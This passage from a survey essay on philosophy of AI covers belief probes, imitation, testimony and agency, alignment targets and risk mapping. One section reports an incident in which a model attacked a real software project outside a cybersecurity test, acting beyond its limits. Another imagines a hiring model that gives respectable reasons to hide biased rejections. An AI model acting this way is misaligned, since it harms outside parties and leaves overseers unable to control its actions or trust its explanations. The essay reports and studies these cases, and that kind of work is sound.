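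Segersven and Henttonen see the test as a way to find out whether a machine can come across as a credible member of a particular social world. An earlier test among rock climbers fits this description well, since the model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. On this view, passing among Finns is little evidence that a machine would pass among climbers, and there may be no single threshold for "passing".

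### Imitating and being an imitation

Some people treat LLMs' successful imitation as evidence of understanding, while others say the models merely imitate understanding. In *Imitation and Large Language Models* (2024), Éloïse Boisseau distinguishes imitative behaviour from the status of being an imitation. Imitative behaviour is something an agent does, as when a child copies a parent's walk, while the status belongs to a thing, such as a plastic flower.

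Boisseau argues that an LLM neither imitates people nor is itself an imitation, and proposes "imitation manufacturing" as a better description. A machine that makes plastic flowers shows how this could be right. It does not imitate anybody, since it is not observing a person and trying to do the same, and it produces imitation flowers without being one. On Boisseau's account, an LLM similarly produces imitations of what people write. This supports a radical denial that the machine understands, because the understanding belongs to the people whose language it reproduces.

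The weakest premise in Boisseau's argument is that an LLM does not engage in imitative behaviour. ChatGPT 5.2 received a description of a game, wrote instructions for passing as a person and then followed them in conversation. This is much closer to what the child does than anything the factory machine does. Boisseau could reply that the instructions were more manufactured text, and that real imitation requires some understanding of whom one is imitating. But if imitation requires understanding, Boisseau needs an independent reason to think the model lacks it, and cannot use the claim that LLMs do not imitate to prove that they do not understand.

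### Four standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) look for evidence of this kind inside the model. They ask what conditions an internal state must meet before it is useful to treat it as a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that an LLM might track which sentences are true because this helps it predict text. They compare this to evolution, where natural selection favours reproduction but humans still track the truth in some domains because doing so helps them reproduce. Sceptics often say that an LLM cannot know anything because all it does is predict the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its way of reaching the goal.

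Economists can get people to reveal their beliefs by paying them. Under the Brier score, someone who announces a probability x for a claim receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false. The expected payment is highest when people announce the probability they actually believe. Someone who is 70% sure, for example, expects 79 cents from announcing 0.7 but only 70 cents from announcing certainty. An LLM cannot receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers have complete access to its internal activity, so they can train a probe to detect whether the model treats a sentence as true. The probe is a small classifier that takes the activity, but not the sentence, as input. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to telling from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim.

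They set four requirements, all of them matters of degree.

Accuracy requires the verdicts to be mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Testing this requires settled claims, which excludes "humans have free will" and most claims in economics. But among settled claims, truth tends to coincide with other properties, such as being easy to verify online.

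A probe built by Azaria and Mitchell met the accuracy requirement on its original data but failed the second requirement, coherence. It scored above 80% on common facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", but the dataset contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about what chance would give on a balanced set, even after some training on other negated sentences.

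Coherence requires consistent verdicts on logically related sentences. A sentence and its negation should get opposite verdicts, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same verdict as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The method should also work for sentences joined by "and". Testing coherence doesn't require knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other.

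Burns and colleagues used a form of coherence to train a probe without labelled answers. But too many things other than truth are coherent. "Most Westerners believe this" behaves much like "this is true" across many sentences, so a probe could track the first and be mistaken for a detector of the second. Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier *Still no lie detector for language models* tested this method and Azaria and Mitchell's, and neither generalised even in very basic ways.

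Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the qualities of job applicants. Without it, nobody could trust a probe on questions whose answers are unknown, which are the ones that matter most. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction in a model's activity that separates true from false can differ between positive and negative statements about cities.

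Use requires the model to draw on the state, in the way appropriate to a belief, when producing text. Researchers can test this by asking the model whether "Paris is in France" is true, changing its internal state from the pattern for truth to the pattern for falsehood, and checking whether its answer gets worse. The result is harder to interpret than in a similar test of grammar, where changing the model's representation of "People" from plural to singular should make it predict "is" instead of "are". The behavior a belief should produce depends on the model's aims, since an honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs but behave quite differently.

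Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four requirements. (Søgaard also wrote the reply to the octopus argument.) They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer, and on single attention heads, which move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy. Shifting the activity along a probe's direction reliably changed later behaviour, which is some evidence of use. Probes trained on varied data found directions for truth that held across domains, which is some evidence of uniformity. Coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads, the "heads" of the title.

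This is considerably better evidence than Herrmann and Levinstein had, but it does not settle every requirement equally well. Changing a model's behaviour by steering shows that a direction has effects, but these could come from making the model more inclined to say "true", whatever it otherwise represents about the sentence. The evidence for coherence remains weak. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports little exact coherence, but treats the departures from it as something to study rather than grounds for denying belief altogether. That seems reasonable, given how incoherent people's beliefs are.

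Others doubt that researchers should start with a model's internals. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that internal methods are too fragile to answer the question unless they are grounded in behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein had preferred internal evidence partly because LLMs' behaviour seemed limited, without long-term planning or clear preferences. That reason has weakened as researchers have given models more decisions to make. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) applies the use requirement to behaviour by comparing a model's stated probabilities with its decisions.

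*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) covers screening for chronic kidney disease, the bluffing game Werewolf and forecasting the results of social science experiments. It concludes that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting what highly capable models do in such settings, and that the probabilities they state are relatively good measures of it. However, a model hiding a belief could also adjust its behaviour, so behavioural evidence may miss deception, and detecting deception is one of the main reasons for wanting probes.

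### Can a machine vouch for a claim?

A model with beliefs might still be unable to assert anything. In *The Testimony Gap* (2025), Robert Sparrow and Gene Flenady start from the widespread view that machines are not moral agents, so people must take responsibility for the consequences of using them. They argue that this view also limits when a machine's output can be a reason to believe something.

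Their first premise, which they take from the philosopher Robert Brandom, is that asserting is an action. On Brandom's account, someone who asserts a claim commits to defending it if challenged and entitles others to rely on it. Sparrow and Flenady infer that asserting requires moral agency. This inference is questionable even if the premise is true. A three-year-old who says that the dog is in the garden has told her parents something, although nobody would hold her morally responsible for getting it wrong. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that adults are already training her to take that responsibility, which nobody is doing with a machine in quite the same sense.

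The argument seems most vulnerable at its second premise, that giving reasons in discourse requires somebody who is answerable for them. A thermometer seems to be a counterexample, because it would give a hiker a good reason to believe that it is freezing even if its maker had died and the company had closed. A natural reply is that the thermometer supplies evidence, not testimony, and that the hiker takes responsibility for trusting it. But a person who checks a chatbot's record and decides to trust it could do the same. The requirement that somebody take responsibility would then be very easy to meet, and much of the gap would disappear.

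The third premise is that machines are not answerable. An LLM can defend a claim when challenged, qualify it or withdraw it, which is much of what people do when they answer for what they have said. But its defence may have little to do with what produced the claim. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job applicants, rejects some because of race or gender, and gives respectable reasons instead. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) test for this kind of mismatch by having models choose between two profiles and comparing the attribute a model reports as most important with the one its choices indicate. A close match would make a model's explanations more trustworthy, but it would not give the model anything to lose by being wrong. The two sides probably disagree mainly about whether being answerable requires having something to lose.

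Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. This is sensible advice for a doctor who passes on a chatbot's diagnosis, even if one rejects the premises. Sparrow and Flenady also warn that people may be held responsible for claims they never made. Green and Michel's account of machines as proxies has this problem whenever a machine's claims go beyond what its owner is committed to.

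### Agency with or without a mind

Floridi's *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, extends the decoupling thesis from solving problems to acting. Floridi holds that LLMs do not think, reason or understand, and that their success calls for a broader idea of agency, not of intelligence. Floridi and Jeff Sanders had already proposed a fairly undemanding idea of agency, which requires no beliefs or desires, in a 2004 paper in *Minds and Machines*. They described an agent as a system that interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus and can change the rules by which its state changes.

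Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein apply a more demanding standard in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). They ask whether LLMs have beliefs, desires and intentions, and divide the question into two parts. The first is whether a model has internal representations of the world. Philosophers have variously required a representation to carry information about what it represents, be caused by it, share its structure or have the function of tracking it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue, partly from research on models' internal workings, that LLMs meet key conditions from each of these theories.

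The second part is whether a model has stable dispositions to act. Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires to a system if this makes good sense of its behaviour. Representationalists also require internal states that help produce the behaviour in the right way. Goldstein and Levinstein find some evidence for such dispositions in experiments where LLMs play strategic games, but consider it inconclusive. They therefore leave open whether LLMs have minds, though they claim that LLMs have robust representations.

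This disagreement with Floridi is narrower than it appears from the titles. Floridi's decoupling thesis is that a system can succeed without being intelligent, which does not imply that every successful system lacks intelligence. To conclude from this thesis that LLMs lack intelligence, Floridi must also claim that nothing like belief contributes to their success. Researchers can test that claim with probes, and Mendozza and Søgaard's steering results count against it, at least for belief in a minimal sense. Floridi could grant that LLMs have such states and deny that these amount to understanding, but he would then need an argument beyond the fact that LLMs work by prediction.

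Desire is harder to establish than belief. A model that makes sensible decisions about kidney screening may only be pursuing the aim described in its prompt, and a different prompt could give it a different aim. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing Test only with a persona prompt, which changed how it presented itself. Actors also change roles, but they have desires that persist after the play ends, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether an LLM has any that persist across prompts.

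## Alignment and risk in the journal, 2020 to 2026

Whether or not an LLM has desires of its own, its developers have to decide how it should respond to requests. This is part of the problem of alignment, which means making an AI system act in accordance with human instructions, intentions, interests or values. These can differ, and Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks which of them developers should aim for. The paper came out one issue before the commentary on GPT-3. It is mainly about reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, but its distinctions apply equally well to chatbots.

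### One request, six answers

Gabriel distinguishes six things an assistant could be aligned with. Each would lead to a different response if a student said, "Get my essay done by midnight," and the essay was a take-home exam whose rules forbid any help.

| Aligned with | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Hands over any finished essay before midnight, perhaps an old one on another subject |
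| Expressed intentions | Writes a good essay on the set question |
| Revealed preferences | Writes one that will just pass, because the student has always settled for that |
| Informed (or ideal) preferences | Waits, because the deadline has moved to Monday and a student who knew this would rather sleep |
| Interests | Coaches the student through writing the essay, so that the student learns something |
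| Values | Declines to help, because helping would be unfair to the other candidates |

Following instructions to the letter is the easiest of these to reject. King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. In the computer game CoastRunners, an agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Gabriel thought that understanding what people intend might require a complete model of human language and culture. LLMs have come much closer to that since 2020, and a current assistant is unlikely to give the student an old essay on another subject. But intentions can be foolish or malicious, so an assistant that understands them perfectly may still do harm.

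Preferences are technically difficult to infer from behaviour because many different preferences fit the same behaviour. A student who plays games the night before an exam may love games, hate writing or be too afraid of failure to start work. Even a reward function that assigns zero to every outcome fits, since it makes every action equally good. Gabriel adds that behaviour reveals little about what people want in emergencies, because they rarely face them. People also want things that harm them, want to control other people's private lives, and learn to want less when they have had little. Better information would correct some of these preferences, but a well-informed person who reasons efficiently can still have cruel goals.

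People disagree less about well-being than about most moral questions, since most people agree that it includes things like health, shelter and friendship. Gabriel therefore treats avoiding damage to people's interests as a rough limit on acceptable AI. Serving people's interests can't be the whole of alignment, because stealing may be in somebody's interest and different people's interests conflict. Gabriel favours aligning AI with values, partly because moral principles can make room for the other aims. For example, an assistant might follow the principle of doing what its user intends unless this would wrong somebody else, in which case it would write a student's job application but not their exam.

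### Principles that people can share

Gabriel doubts that engineers can work out how to give machines values and leave the choice of values to other people later. An agent that maximises reward resembles an act utilitarian, who always does whatever produces the most happiness overall. Rights, however, rule out some actions even when those actions would produce a higher total. A programmer could attach a large penalty to every violation of a right, but the agent would then violate one person's right to prevent two other violations, which many defenders of rights would forbid.

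Gabriel mainly argues that developers should not try to identify the true moral theory and program it in. Each leading Western theory either has implications that seem badly wrong in some cases or leaves a lot undecided. Even someone who found the true theory couldn't expect to convince everyone, because, as the philosopher John Rawls held, reasonable people disagree about how to live. Building one moral doctrine into a powerful technology would impose that doctrine on people who reject it. Gabriel instead looks for fair principles that people with different moral views could each accept for their own reasons, and suggests three ways to find them.

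Developers could start from what people already agree on, such as human rights, which have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But the most widely accepted rights mainly limit what others may do to a person, so they give an assistant little help in choosing among the many actions they allow. Codes of AI ethics also seem to agree. A survey of 84 documents found five shared principles, including transparency and fairness. Some of this agreement is only verbal, because "fairness" can mean an unbiased procedure or a fair share of the benefits. Companies also wrote the largest share of the codes, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little part in them.

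Behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", people imagine choosing principles without knowing their place in society or their own moral beliefs, so they can't choose rules that favour themselves. This method does not depend on existing agreement. Gabriel thinks they would choose safety, probably some human control, and perhaps a rule that AI must bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off. It is less clear why a devout person should feel bound by a choice they would make without knowing their own faith.

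The remaining possibility is to add up people's actual views. This can fail even when everyone is consistent. Suppose three people rank an assistant's priorities:

- Ana puts privacy first, then safety, then helpfulness.
- Ben puts safety first, then helpfulness, then privacy.
- Cem puts helpfulness first, then privacy, then safety.

If two of three people prefer privacy to safety, two prefer safety to helpfulness, and two prefer helpfulness to privacy, the majority has no first choice. Work begun by Condorcet and Kenneth Arrow shows that any consistent rule for combining rankings breaks some condition that looks very mild. Gabriel is more hopeful about public discussion and voting, which can give principles legitimacy because people have actually endorsed them. Somebody still has to decide who votes and on what. A majority might also vote against a human right. Gabriel suggests combining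 the methods but does not say which should prevail in such a conflict.

### Calculating with values

In 2023 the journal published a method for computing which rules best fit a society's values. It starts from a list of possible rules, each of which obliges, permits or forbids an action in some situation. For each value, one number between −1 and 1 rates doing the action and another rates not doing it. An obligation to do the action then promotes the value by

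(rating for doing it − rating for not doing it) / 2

A prohibition gets the obligation's number with the opposite sign, and a permission gets a chosen fraction of the obligation's number. A program multiplies each number by the weight of the value, adds the results, and picks the compatible set of rules with the highest total.

The worked example is about agents who find rubbish in their way. Clearing it up rates 0.8 for civility and −0.5 for timeliness, while leaving it rates 0 and 0.5. An obligation to clear it therefore promotes civility by 0.4 and demotes timeliness by 0.5. If civility has a weight of 2 and timeliness 1, the rule scores 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. This is the highest score, since an obligation to clear up all the rubbish in sight scores 0 and permission to kick it aside scores −1. If both values have a weight of 1, however, the three rules score −0.1, −0.5 and 0 respectively,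 so permission to kick the rubbish aside scores highest.

The results depend just as heavily on whose ratings the method uses. With survey answers from 2017 on religion and permissiveness, it selects rules that permit divorce and allow homosexual couples to adopt in Sweden and the Czech Republic, and rules that prohibit both in Albania. Gabriel's argument gives a reason to distrust the Albanian result. The survey answers include preferences about how other people should live, and Gabriel denies that wide support within a society is enough to justify an oppressive practice, so rules that closely fit a society's values can still treat some of its members unfairly.

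Applying the method to an LLM would be even harder, because the method needs a list of actions, a list of candidate rules, a ranking of values and numerical ratings, all known in advance. An LLM accepts any request in words, so nobody can list everything it might do, and its training does not produce a table of values that researchers could look up. They could ask it to rate actions, but it might not act on its ratings.

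A case from July 2026 shows how wide that gap can be. During a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project unrelated to the test, though it caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated repeats, the model often attacked even where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. AISI (2026) defines alignment as reliably acting as intended and within the limits given, which is close to Gabriel's "expressed intentions", and the model failed by that standard.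 Its answers suggest that it could often tell what Gabriel's other standards required too, so choosing a better one would not have been enough. The model may not have been simply indifferent, since it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

### Counting the risks

Hagendorff (2024), in *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, measured how much attention the ethics literature gives to problems like these. Hagendorff searched three databases with 29 keywords, along with the AI research tool Elicit, and found 1,674 results from 2021 onwards. Removing duplicates and screening the rest left 162 papers, and reference lists and later monitoring brought the total to 179. Hagendorff then labelled every claim about harms, benefits or what people ought to do, paragraph by paragraph, adding a new label for each new issue. This produced 378 issues in 19 topic areas.

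Fairness ranked first by a long way, safety second and alignment ninth, just behind education. The border between safety and alignment is rather arbitrary. Hagendorff puts power-seeking and evading shutdown under safety, but puts deceptive alignment, where a system only appears to share its developers' aims, under alignment. A reader interested in AI systems that act against people's wishes would have to look at both. The ranking counts mentions, and one article can mention an issue many times, so it measures how much people write about a risk and is a poor guide to how likely or serious the risk is.

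Hagendorff suspects that some risks became prominent through repetition. Many papers said that LLMs could help people create pathogens, for instance, but their citations led back to a handful of experiments that could not support the claim. In the preprint of early 2024, Hagendorff goes further and calls existential risk, deceptive alignment, power-seeking and shutdown evasion "fictitious threats". Hagendorff also lists cyberattacks among the concerns with little evidence, a judgment that has held up poorly now that a model has attempted a cyberattack on people outside its test. One attempt is not evidence of an existential risk, but it makes "fictitious" a poor word for the general worry about AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. Hagendorff's complaint that the literature rarely considered agents has held up much better.

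*Minds and Machines* itself seems to have published very little directly about such risks. researchr lists the contents of the first three issues of 2025, and none of the titles mentions catastrophic risk or misaligned LLMs. The three titles that dblp lists for March 2026 do not mention them either. They concern the EU's AI Act, human expression and judges who work with AI. However, a paper can discuss these risks without mentioning them in its title, as Hagendorff's review does with existential risk.

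### Trust, authority and expression

The journal's papers on LLMs have paid more attention to how talking and writing with machines affects people. One worry in Hagendorff's review is that people who think of a chatbot as human will trust it too much. In 2024 Luciano Floridi and Anna Christina Nobre blamed part of the confusion on vocabulary. AI researchers borrowed psychological words such as "learning" and "attention", while psychologists and neuroscientists borrowed words from computing, so machines and minds came to sound alike.

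Simon Coghlan doubted, also in 2024, that people are so easily misled. They may talk and behave as though a machine had feelings without believing that it does, much as a driver can plead with a car that won't start. This seems true of much everyday talk, so people's language is weak evidence of what they believe. The same caution applies to news coverage. Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund (2025) examined how ChatGPT changed the media's narratives about AI, using frame semantics, which sorts sentences by the kind of situation they describe and the role each participant has in it. "AI threatens jobs" and "doctors use AI" give AI different roles, but a reader can read the first headline without thinking that software has intentions.

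Coghlan's point does not remove the problem of trust, because people can rely too heavily on something they know has no feelings. For example, drivers have followed satellite navigation into rivers.

Öhman's own 2024 paper is about authority of this kind. It compares LLMs to gods in the anthropological sense, as figures through which a group's ancestors seem to speak with one voice. An LLM is trained on what people wrote in the past, and Öhman fears that its users will defer to the past on decisions they should make themselves. The comparison leaves out the developers, who train a model further after it has learned from old texts and so strongly influence its answers. Still, the worry also applies to Gabriel's project. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, since people may now accept injustices that later generations will condemn. A model trained on existing writing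 could make those injustices harder to notice.

Sylvie Delacroix (2025) is interested in interfaces that show uncertainty, which might make a model sound less authoritative. They would help most where the model's uncertainty predicts its errors well, but they would not close the testimony gap, since a model that expresses uncertainty is still not answerable for its statements. Uncertainty about a moral question also differs from uncertainty about a fact such as a birthday. An interface could show that people disagree about assisted dying, for example, but "60%" beside one of the answers would be hard to interpret.

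Scott Robbins and Inga Blundell's *Losing Our Voice?* (2026) concerns the degradation of human expression by generative AI. Hagendorff had found related worries in earlier literature, including that writing styles would become more alike and individual expression would suffer. This problem differs from the "semantic garbage" that Floridi and Chiriatti predicted in 2020, and from modal drift, in which plausible errors build up in public information. A letter of condolence written by an LLM may be accurate, tactful and better written than anything its sender could manage, but the bereaved person may still have wanted to know what the sender would have said.
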